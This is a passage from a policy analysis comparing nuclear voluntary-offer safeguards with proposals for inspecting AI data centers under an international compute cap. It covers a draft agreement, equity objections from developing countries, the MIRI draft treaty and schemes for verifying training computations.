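There is a reasonable argument for scheduling inspections earlier than Belfield does. Physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), whereas the UN board expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years. A government that wanted to make an offer in 2027 could open its facilities and records to inspectors long before it could offer reliable monitoring inside the chips.

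No published proposal appears to apply the nuclear voluntary offers to AI in detail. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) comes close, matching 24 IAEA verification tools with possible AI versions. It mentions voluntary-offer agreements but does not examine how they work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two AI leaders on verification more generally.

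### A draft agreement

The draft below is an illustration, and no government or research group has proposed it. It adapts the American nuclear safeguards agreement for a state that offers some of its data centers for inspection by an international AI agency, which does not yet exist. "Model weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Draft article | What it would provide | Nuclear model |
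|---|---|---|
| 1. Eligible sites | The state lists every data center with the computing power of 10,000 or more H100-class chips, except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. It can add or remove sites by notice. | Articles 1(b) and 34 |
| 2. Selection | The agency chooses which listed sites to inspect and can change its choice. The state cannot substitute another site. | Article 2(b) |
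| 3. Competing companies | The agency spreads inspections so that companies in a similar position carry a similar burden. | Article 2(c) |
| 4. Same procedures | Inspectors work as they do at similar sites in countries that must accept inspection. | Article 3(c) |
| 5. Secrets | Inspectors ask only for what they need to verify the number of chips and the amount of computing used for training. They do not receive model weights, training data, source code or customers' data. | Articles 5, 8, 9 and 46 |
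| 6. Reporting tier | Other listed sites report if the agency asks. They send a site description, a chip inventory, monthly changes and the size of each large training run. | The protocol |
| 7. Removal | Before removing a selected site, the state gives the date and the number and type of chips there. | Article 34(b) |
| 8. Costs | Each side pays its own costs, and the agency pays for extra tests it requests. | Article 14 |
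| 9. Review | The state and the agency review the threshold and the procedures every two years. | New, though Article 47 has the IAEA re-examine design information as technology changes |

The threshold in draft Article 1 would exempt small operators. Even at peak speed, a site just above it would need months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The nuclear agreement has a similar minimum, since it generally counts a place as a facility if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material.

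The national-security exclusion would cause more trouble with data centers than it does with reactors. A cloud company can serve a hospital and a defense ministry from the same hall, so a government could find a security reason to exclude almost any large commercial site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a partial remedy of keeping AI data centers off sensitive military sites, where inspections could leak information. Letting states offer parts of sites, as the British and French agreements do, would also help, because a state could list one hall and exclude the next.

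The United States offered to accept nuclear safeguards once they were "being generally applied" in other countries, so American plants came under procedures that already existed. Draft Article 4 cannot rely on existing procedures in this way, because no country has compulsory AI inspections. If the leaders made their offers first, the agency would develop its procedures in their data centers and then use them in other countries. The procedures would suit the most advanced sites, but the leaders' companies would have the first chance to weaken them.

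Under draft Article 5, the agency could adapt the accounting method that inspectors use for uranium. The nuclear agreement defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between what the books say a plant holds and what a physical count finds. For chips, the sum would be:

chips unaccounted for = (opening count + arrivals − departures) − chips found

If a site began the year with 100,000 chips, received 8,000 and sent away 3,000, its books would show 105,000. If inspectors found 104,400, the operator would have to explain the missing 600. Inspectors could make this check without learning anything about the models, but they would need records or measurements to work out how the operator had used the chips.

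Inspectors could take other measurements without exposing a company's models. According to the UN board, tamper-detecting meters fitted to existing hardware could record how much power chips use and how much data passes between them, but not the content of the computation. The IAEA checks that a plant matches its declared design, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says similar checks could help confirm that a data center has no hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. Brundage would also let inspectors audit the AI systems themselves against safety and security standards. The draft leaves out these audits because companies would probably resist them more than any other kind of access, and a cap on compute does not need them.

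For the reporting tier, Krawec suggests a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering a data center's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low because it would need a central body with the power to make companies report. Under a voluntary offer, the state could supply part of that power by requiring its own companies to report, though the United States might need a new law to do so. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, let alone how many chips they have.

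### Which data centers the agency would choose

The IAEA's two criteria for selecting American plants would be fairly easy to apply to data centers. "Advanced design" would probably cover sites with the newest chips, or with a network that lets an unusually large number of chips work on one training run. A group of sites linked closely enough to train one model together would qualify too. "Sensitive in international competition" would cover sites where companies train models they sell abroad, and sites that rent computing to foreign customers.

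Both criteria would select the main training sites of companies such as OpenAI and Google and of their Chinese competitors. They would probably also select the largest cloud sites, such as the 960-megawatt Amazon campus that Belfield shows next to a nuclear power plant. The United States already lists plants of this type for the IAEA.

These criteria were written for a commercial problem, and a compute cap would need at least one more, which is whether a site is big enough to break the cap. A site with 40,000 older chips, each a quarter as fast as an H100, has the same nominal capacity as one with 10,000 H100s. It would be on the list under draft Article 1, but neither nuclear criterion would give the agency much reason to visit it. A site that served only domestic customers could go unvisited for the same reason.

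Draft Article 3 would complicate the choice because so few companies are involved. If one company owned six of the ten largest sites, inspecting all ten would put most of the burden on that company, while inspecting one site per company would leave five of its six uninspected. The IAEA's rotation among American plants in the 1980s offers a compromise, but the AI agency would have to rotate faster. Belfield notes that chips can become outdated within a few years or even months, so a company whose turn came late might have replaced much of its equipment by then.

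### Which benefits would survive a small offer

The commercial argument requires a broad list of sites but not many inspections. Suppose one state lists 60 data centers and the agency inspects six a year in rotation, so each site is visited every ten years on average. Another state lists only six, and the agency inspects all of them every year. The two offers cost the agency about the same, but under the first, any company with a large data center might be inspected next, while under the second, everyone knows which companies will never be inspected. A Brazilian competitor therefore has good reason to prefer the first. Even a list of 60 would do little to reassure it, though, if it left out the leading developers' newest sites.

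A voluntary offer costs little only if the agency inspects few sites. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation recounts that the United States and Britain together had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting every one of them would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. The imbalance could be greater for AI, because a few companies in the two leading countries own so much of the computing power. Inspecting every site in those countries might take up most of the agency's budget. Low cost is a good argument for a first step, but it becomes weaker with every site the agency adds.

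The practice argument is strongest for a small offer. Inspectors could learn much more from repeated visits to one advanced data center, with good access, than from a long list of sites that only sent in reports. The visits would have to continue for longer than those at Portsmouth did because AI equipment changes so quickly. The agency would also have to keep its inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI companies to want to hire them, and report that the OPCW already loses experienced staff because of a seven-year limit on employment. A tiny program could lose most of its knowledge if two or three people left.

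The promise of later widening is the least certain of the four. The American offer grew on paper while inspections shrank to a single vault. An AI leader that meant to widen its offer would do better to write the growth into the agreement at the start, by promising a minimum number of inspected sites that rises every two years and agreeing to replace any selected site it removes. A government unwilling to accept those terms when its offer covered only five data centers would probably be no more willing when the agency asked for fifty.

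## The case that a voluntary offer leaves the inequality in place

Critics of a voluntary offer complain that it deals with the least important inequality, though they could agree that it would be cheap and would give inspectors useful practice. A compute cap could treat countries unequally in who bears the burden of inspection, who may carry out the largest training runs, and who writes the rules and controls the supply of chips. An American offer to open ten data centers would spread the burden of inspection a little more evenly, but a Brazilian company would be no freer to train a large model, and Brazil would have no more influence over the cap or its own supply of chips.

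### The burden of inspection

The same inspection can burden one country more than another. Google could assign a compliance team to it. A country with one large data center and no AI regulator would have to set up an office to receive the inspectors and keep the chip records. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, raised a similar worry in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (May 2026), which opposes AI standards that "many countries may lack the capacity to implement".

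Some critics want the leading AI countries to carry a heavier burden than others, not an equal one. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports that two civil-society groups have asked governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. The principle comes from climate agreements, where it means that the countries that contributed most to the problem, and are most able to act, should do more. Under a compute cap, it would put the strictest inspections in the United States and China, whereas a voluntary offer would make inspection compulsory everywhere except in those two countries.

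### Who may train the largest models

The NPT lets five states keep weapons that it denies to everyone else, whereas a compute cap could apply to every country. If no training run anywhere could exceed 10²⁶ operations, American and Brazilian companies would face the same rule. On paper, the cap would remove much of the inequality that the NPT made permanent.

A limit on new training runs would leave some of the inequality in place, because the leaders would keep the models they had already trained. A cap on each country's total computing power, based on what it owns today, would be worse. The UN's independent scientific panel estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*. If the cap froze those shares, the other 191 UN members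 would divide the remaining 10 percent, or about 0.05 percent each on average.

The larger problem is that the leaders could withdraw their offer. Suppose the United States takes a data center with 100,000 H100-class chips off its list and tells the agency the date and the number of chips, as Article 7 of the draft agreement requires. At peak speed, the site could then complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the cap, in just under four months. When the site returned to the list, inspectors would find all 100,000 chips, and that count alone would not reveal the run.

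The same withdrawal clause does less harm in the nuclear agreement, because the NPT does not forbid the United States to put plutonium in a warhead and the IAEA learns how much has left. A training run above the cap would break the AI treaty's central promise and might leave nothing for a later inspector to count. The agreement could require the operator to hand over its computing records for the months when the site was withdrawn, but then the site would hardly have left the inspection system. The government would also not have to give notice for a site it had never listed.

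Brazil could not do this, because its data centers would be under compulsory inspection. The two countries would have the same legal limit, but only Brazil would have to prove that it was complying.

The critics may overstate how easily a leader could cheat. An employee might reveal it, or a company might release a suspiciously good model. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would watch each other's largest sites, and each government would notice if the other removed a site from its inspection list at an odd time. Brazil or Kenya would have far less intelligence about these sites. The two leaders might therefore be content with weak inspections of each other, while every other country had to trust them.

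### Who writes the rules and supplies the chips

Even if the United States and China opened every large data center to inspection, most other governments would still depend on them for computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of cloud regions where companies rent out AI chips, with 49 in the United States and China and 52 in the rest of the world. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to models whose trained weights anyone can download would deepen this dependence and push users toward unsupervised systems.

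The United States has already tried to impose something close to a national compute cap on other countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers, according to Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies US restricts AI chip exports to Poland* (2025). Eighteen close allies faced no new restrictions. Countries in the middle tier could import up to 50,000 advanced processors, or twice that if they aligned their policies on export controls, energy and technology security with Washington's. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) puts about 150 countries in this tier. The third tier was already barred from buying advanced chips. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared the system to Allied rationing in the First World War.

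The complaints came quickly, many of them from American allies:

- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*.
- The European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, in their *Joint Statement*, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk".
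- The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the measures treated EU members and NATO allies unequally.
- PISM (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs, counted 17 of the 27 EU members under restriction and found the criteria for the top tier unclear.

Much of this was about rank. Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) stressed in its headline that Poland was in the same group as Mongolia and Nigeria. In their short statement, the Baltic ministers objected to their countries' exclusion from the top list but did not question whether Washington should have such a list. Nigeria's government could not have made its case by objecting only to its own exclusion.

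*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the caps would push middle-tier countries toward open-source AI, with China as its patron. It listed Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026, among the countries likely to suffer most. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 but has since written its own export rules.

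In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Commerce Department, and the suspension affected users in Europe and elsewhere (China Daily, 2026). Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", almost the same words she had used 17 months earlier. The department let access resume at the end of the month, according to a Pakistani essay, *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026). The essay compares American AI policy with Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program under which the United States shared civil nuclear technology with countries that accepted its oversight. Pakistan later faced decades of American sanctions over its nuclear program. The essay concludes that Washington leased its expertise and kept "the right of eviction".

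American chip controls and model suspensions would have been just as unwelcome in Poland or Pakistan if foreign inspectors had been counting chips in Virginia. This is probably the critics' best evidence, but no country has compulsory AI inspections yet, so no government has had reason to complain about bearing them alone. If a draft treaty required inspections only of latecomers, governments might complain much more about the burden of inspection.

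### What other governments are asking for

Official statements at the UN in 2026 were mostly about influence and access. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (July 2026), the group said in Geneva that AI governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by those" with the greatest technological capabilities. It asked for computing infrastructure, financing and technology transfer, and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The UN acknowledged in its description of the Geneva meeting, in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

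The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, made the same point to the Security Council in September. She said developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" shaped by others, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The Bangladeshi foreign minister, who chaired the UN debate that month, said that 128 delegations had spoken about AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

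Brazil put access to computing on the agenda of the G20, the group of large economies, when it held the presidency. The declaration from its presidency called for emerging economies to have better opportunities to use data and computing resources, according to Heise's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*.

India, which refused to join the NPT, has objected most directly to who holds control. In September its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries not to "accept or legitimise choke points" in supply chains, finance or connectivity, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar urges Global South*. In October he rejected the nuclear comparison, according to NDTV's *Mother Of All Technologies*. He said governments could regulate nuclear technology, but it had "very limited users", whereas everybody will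 have a stake in AI. He did not want AI controlled "by forces on which they have no say".

On December 3, however, Jaishankar said that countries do not have to be equal in technology as long as they are innovative and nimble, according to Mohan in *Rapid technological advances will make the world riskier, says Jaishankar*. India has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains. A government that objects to choke points may still accept one that works in its favor. Such a government would gain more from a reliable supply of chips than from inspections in Virginia.

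China has promised developing countries equal treatment more explicitly than any other large power. In May 2025 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke of their right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing" (Zhang 2025, *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment*). In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of a "new historical injustice" if some countries had less access to AI than others, and he cautioned governments against applying national-security arguments to too much of the technology, according to the Hindustan Times article on sovereign AI. The same article cites reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to some of China's most advanced models.

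A Chinese voluntary offer would be hard to reconcile with these words. It would include a national-security exclusion that Beijing alone interpreted, giving Chinese companies an exemption that companies in other developing countries lacked. China could avoid the contradiction by accepting the same inspections as Brazil or Indonesia, but no Chinese statement has proposed this.

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a September commentary in the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, responds to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two governments had just set up while 20 other countries and the EU were calling for a UN-backed regime. It accepts that a private channel may reduce the risk of miscalculation between Washington and Beijing. But it warns that a dialogue about strategic stability could grow into an attempt by the two leaders to set rules for everyone, with the definitions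 of an "incident" and a "capability threshold" fixed before anyone else saw them. It calls for the channel to connect to a wider system that other countries can "see, audit and trust".

An offer to an international agency would partly achieve that, because the inspectors would report to a body that other countries belonged to. But those countries might learn little, because an AI agency would probably have to keep its findings as confidential as the IAEA does.

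### Whether a smaller inequality is worth having

Supporters of an offer can reply that inspecting six American data centers is better than inspecting none. The objecting countries would give up almost nothing, and they could keep demanding chips, votes and compulsory inspection.

Critics answer that a token measure makes a permanent inequality easier to defend. An American diplomat could truthfully tell a conference that the United States accepts inspection, and few delegates would check how many sites the inspectors had visited. Other governments might also accept permanent, compulsory inspection in return for a list of sites open to inspection that the leaders could shorten the next year. Once those governments had signed, they would have little left to bargain with.

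This answer assumes that the leaders would otherwise concede more, but recent American policy gives little reason to think so. The United States announced the 2025 chip tiers and the November 2026 licensing rule without offering to let anyone inspect its own data centers. A small offer is a gain if the realistic alternative is no offer.

The critics' argument about the trade is stronger. A government could welcome an American or Chinese offer and still refuse to make a permanent commitment in return. It could insist, for example, that its own duty to admit inspectors would lapse if the number of inspected sites in either leading country fell below an agreed minimum. The NPT has no such condition, so Japan's obligations stayed the same when IAEA inspections in the United States dwindled to a single vault.

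## The case for compulsory inspection of every large data center

Some researchers want the United States and China to accept the same compulsory inspections as Japan or Brazil, at every data center above a set size, instead of choosing which sites to open to inspectors. They argue that the AI systems a cap aims to prevent would probably appear first in the United States or China.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they estimate that a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Inspectors would therefore need access to both leaders immediately and to everyone else soon afterwards.

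They also considered letting owners submit their chips for monitoring voluntarily, but rejected the idea because some owners would refuse, and Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. A list of sites chosen by the state, with a national-security exclusion that the state interpreted itself, would probably feed the same suspicion.

Each government would decide whether to join, as with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but those that joined could not choose which of their sites were inspected. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, the IAEA depends on the consent of its member states and cannot enforce anything alone, and an AI agency would be in the same position.

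*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the NPT, with its IAEA safeguards, and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for binding inspection. The chemical treaty is the better precedent for inspecting AI leaders because it exempts no class of states. Any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, including the United States, where Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring companies to comply.

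### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed and most severe design for compulsory inspection. MIRI argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods could wipe out humanity.

The proposal would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a twentieth of the training compute Belfield reports for GPT-4, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Owners could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval.

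Each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days it would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and numbers, which it would update at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

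These rules would close the main loophole in a voluntary offer, which is that a government can take a site with 100,000 chips off the list for a few months and then put it back. A government could still leave the treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its covered chips out of the country or permanently disable them. It is hard to imagine the United States giving up its chips this way, even if a treaty required it.

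The 16-chip threshold follows from MIRI's low cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A site with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in just over a day. A list limited to sites with at least 10,000 chips would suit a cap of 10²⁶, but it would leave out many sites that could exceed MIRI's cap within a week.

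Such small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with about 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their treaty text gives governments 120 days to round up every covered cluster, but in an appendix they expect the smallest ones to remain unregistered until the second year.

A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate continuous inspections. Inspectors on site would have cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, and the operator's declarations of what the chips were doing. They could also have the declared computations rerun to check whether the results matched.

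If the technical body decided that it still lacked enough assurance about some chips, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Under the American nuclear agreement, by contrast, doubts about a plant lead to consultations and perhaps a complaint to the IAEA's Board while the plant keeps running.

No country would be exempt, although military and intelligence data centers could get lighter treatment, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that this might hurt the agreement if other countries saw it as unfair. Even this lighter treatment would be stricter than the national-security exclusion in the nuclear offers, because a government would have to declare the site and inspectors would have to satisfy themselves that nobody was training a banned model there.

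The draft is much less equal in who controls the inspectors. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site would need the agreement of both, so either could block one on its own territory. A Brazilian company planning a run of 10²³ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at its data center, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Brazil would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which only council members fund.

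*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an alternative version. It sets the same training limits, but an International Superintelligence Agency would carry out the inspections under a 15-member council. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to countries elected by region. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so the United States could not by itself block one in Virginia. The agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. All members would pay, on a scale based on the UN's.

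Governments that object to unequal rules would have good reason to prefer this version. The MIRI draft would require every party to admit inspectors, but it would give the two leaders more formal power than the NPT gives the nuclear-weapon states, which cannot veto IAEA inspections in Japan.

### Checking computations without seeing them

The MIRI draft relies mostly on people on site. Two other designs from July 2025 focus on the harder problem of how one government could confirm what another's chips computed without learning the other's secrets.

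*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centers, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power a model needs, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A verification method that works under all four assumptions would not need to exempt any state.

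They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-center computations today, but that governments probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme would work like this:

1. While a company's chips train a model, the hardware produces short codes for the data, the program and the model. Each code, called a cryptographic commitment, fixes the content without revealing it.
2. The company gives the codes to the other government and keeps the content.
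3. The company later sends the encrypted content to a neutral data center that the governments have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that it matches the codes.
4. The other government runs its tests on the content inside that data center. It learns only the results, for example that the run stayed below the cap.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce such codes. Otherwise, governments could install devices in the network that connects the chips and record codes for everything that passes through. Harack and colleagues think designing and deploying these devices might take as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. They also say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of the network approach.

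Under this scheme, a company therefore declares mainly a set of codes. Governments would inspect one another's hardware in all the relevant data centers and then monitor it, so that nobody could add an unrecorded connection. The report leaves open whether an international agency should oversee this or governments should check each other directly. For armed forces, it suggests research into data centers built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and monitor but the owner could then move to a secret location.

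*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It divides the inspectors' job into checking that declared computations happened as the company described them and checking that nobody is running undeclared ones, in either a known or a hidden data center. These tasks closely match the IAEA's job of checking whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

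The paper then describes six kinds of evidence:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips log what they have run, for confidential analysis | Someone may have tampered with the chips, and insecure ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
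| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing a site has done, and the declared work must add up to that total | Unsolved technical problems, and separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
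| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensors would work somewhat like the IAEA's material accounts. If the meters at a site indicated that its chips did 1,000 hours of work, but the company's declared jobs explained only 700, the company would have to account for the other 300.

If Baker and colleagues are right that each full layer could verify compliance alone, a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. But they also expect that skilled cheats could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done, and only the three that rely on people will be available soon. They don't propose an inspecting agency or a list of exempt states. They assume that any state might be determined to hide a violation, and that the parties would vet the monitoring devices together.

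The three designs have overlapping authors. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Brundage, who wants an "IAEA for AI", co-wrote both the Oxford report and the six-layer paper. The shared conclusion that verification is feasible therefore carries less weight than it would if three unconnected groups had reached it.

### Which nuclear tools have an AI counterpart

Krawec, who takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", groups the IAEA's tools by three sources of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and what analysts find elsewhere. Much of the system's strength comes from comparing the three.

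The main tools of comprehensive safeguards have these AI counterparts:

| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Itemized declarations of nuclear material | A register of chips and other hardware at every large data center | Krawec rates this low until a central body can require it |
| Checks that a plant matches its design | Checks for undeclared halls, power lines or network links | Inspectors could begin once they had access |
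| Seals and cameras | Cameras, power meters, network taps and tamper-proof cases around servers | Cameras exist, but Baker and colleagues list the cases and taps among the things still to design or identify |
| Searches for undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity data, chip sales records, public reports and challenge inspections | Good for the largest sites, poor for small clusters |

The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear plants around the world, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

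Krawec is most optimistic about searching public information. The IAEA has a database that automatically collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and plant. Analysts then check the entries. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar public database on AI models and chip shipments without permission from any government or company. Such a database could help an agency notice that a country's register was missing a site, but it couldn't give inspectors access to the site.

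Nuclear inspectors can detect past activity at a plant from traces of nuclear material, a method with no obvious equivalent for AI because chips keep no such residue of a training run. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors assessing what an AI system can do also have nothing to count as they would count centrifuges. It adds that an inspector who judges a model's abilities has to be about as capable as its developer, which is not true of someone counting centrifuges.

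This objection is strong against inspections that would certify models as safe, but weaker against a compute cap, because inspectors would only need to establish how much computing a company had done. However, Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could do with about 4 × 10²² operations what had once taken 10²⁴. Inspections of large data centers would gradually miss more of the training that matters, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods and has inspectors interview researchers.

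### The price of inspecting everything

Companies would object most strongly to exposing their secrets. Under the MIRI draft, a company that wanted approval for a training run would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and the system would log who had looked at what, but inspectors could still remember the ideas they saw. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the risks of their plan.

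The neutral data center in the Oxford report is the best answer to this, since the other government would see only test results, but nobody has built one. For the next few years, governments would have to either let inspectors see too much or accept that inspectors can't be sure of what they are seeing.

Scher and colleagues answer complaints about government intrusion with American examples. The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. Under the MIRI draft, companies would keep ownership of their chips. Large data centers could stay where they were, and owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

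But those inspectors all work for the American government, and a Chinese official stationed permanently in a Virginia data center would be new. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. It let each side monitor the gates of certain former missile plants on the other's territory for up to thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the site and x-ray some of them, but they could not go inside. This precedent supports foreign monitoring of a data center's power and network connections more than it supports letting foreign inspectors into the server halls.

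The cost of inspectors, relative to the value of the chips they inspect, would depend mostly on the size of the site. Keeping one inspector at a data center around the clock takes about five people. At the IAEA salaries that Andersson Sundén and colleagues report, those five would cost $400,000 to $650,000 a year, roughly the price of a 16-chip cluster. At the same price per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would hold about $3 billion of chips, and the inspectors would cost around 0.02 percent of that each year. Compulsory inspection of very large data centers would therefore be cheap compared with the hardware it covered. Inspecting small clusters where they stand would be far too expensive, so the MIRI draft would require their owners to move them into shared facilities.

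A more serious difficulty is that the technology is unfinished. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features inside chips need two to five years of development, and they say they have seen little progress since it was published. In the meantime, they suggest that inspectors could have operators connect the chips with slower cables. With current methods, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so slower cables would make large training runs impractical while leaving the chips useful for existing services. Developers might eventually find training methods that need less communication, and the draft would restrict research on those too.

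The power-off rule is their fallback. If Harack and colleagues are right that data-center rules are unverifiable today, the technical body might have to order many sites to shut down when the treaty took effect, or accept weaker assurance than the rule demands. Shutdowns would affect the United States and China most because they own most of the world's computing power. That would satisfy countries that want the leaders to carry the heavier burden, but it would also make the leaders' consent much harder to get.

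Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they describe how governments might work up to it. The United States and China would begin with declarations and limited information sharing, then exchange confidential annual reports that included the locations and capacities of their data centers. They would test verification methods on each other before accepting a cap. Once in force, the treaty could cover the largest sites first. Governments might have ten days to declare and consolidate every data center with more than 100,000 H100-class chips, and another thirty days for those with more than 10,000.

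The early steps would look much like a voluntary offer but would reverse the NPT's order of inspection, with most of the first inspections in the United States and China. Delaying inspection of smaller sites would give governments more time to hide chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. That risk is probably worth accepting, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Under a cap at that level, the agency could look for small clusters later.

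## Whether the nuclear offers satisfied the states that objected

The United States and Britain aimed their offers mainly at Japan and the European Community members that had no nuclear weapons. These governments dropped most of their complaint about unequal inspection and joined the NPT, but it is much harder to show that they joined because of the offers.

### The dispute of 1967

In early 1967, the American draft of the NPT's inspection article covered only countries without nuclear weapons. Companies in those countries expected inspectors to interrupt their work and see their designs, while their American competitors would have neither problem. They also expected to pay for expensive checks that their rivals would avoid, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary by DTIRP, a US defense program that prepares sites for treaty inspections. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign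 minister, discussed industrial espionage with the US secretaries of state and defense in Washington that February, according to a National Security Archive chronology.

The idea of an American offer was circulating within weeks. In March 1967 Fisher, in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, attached a draft message to President Johnson. It suggested that an offer to admit inspectors to American civil plants would calm allied fears of espionage and interference. Members of Congress whom officials had sounded out favored the idea.

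The memorandum also mentions West Germany's fear that Soviet citizens working for the IAEA would inspect its plants, a fear that no American offer could remove. Washington answered that IAEA rules already let a country refuse particular inspectors, and that it would support West Germany if anyone challenged a refusal.

The hardest argument was about Euratom, which already ran inspections in the Community. Its members without nuclear weapons wanted the IAEA to check Euratom's work rather than repeat it. The Soviet Union dismissed this as self-inspection. An internal history of the negotiations by Fisher's agency, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified, spends far more pages on this dispute than on the offers.

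The history also records what else worried the allies:

- Italy's senior diplomat Roberto Gaja said that his country's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He was also afraid that France, a Euratom member with nuclear weapons, would escape Euratom's controls and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbors.
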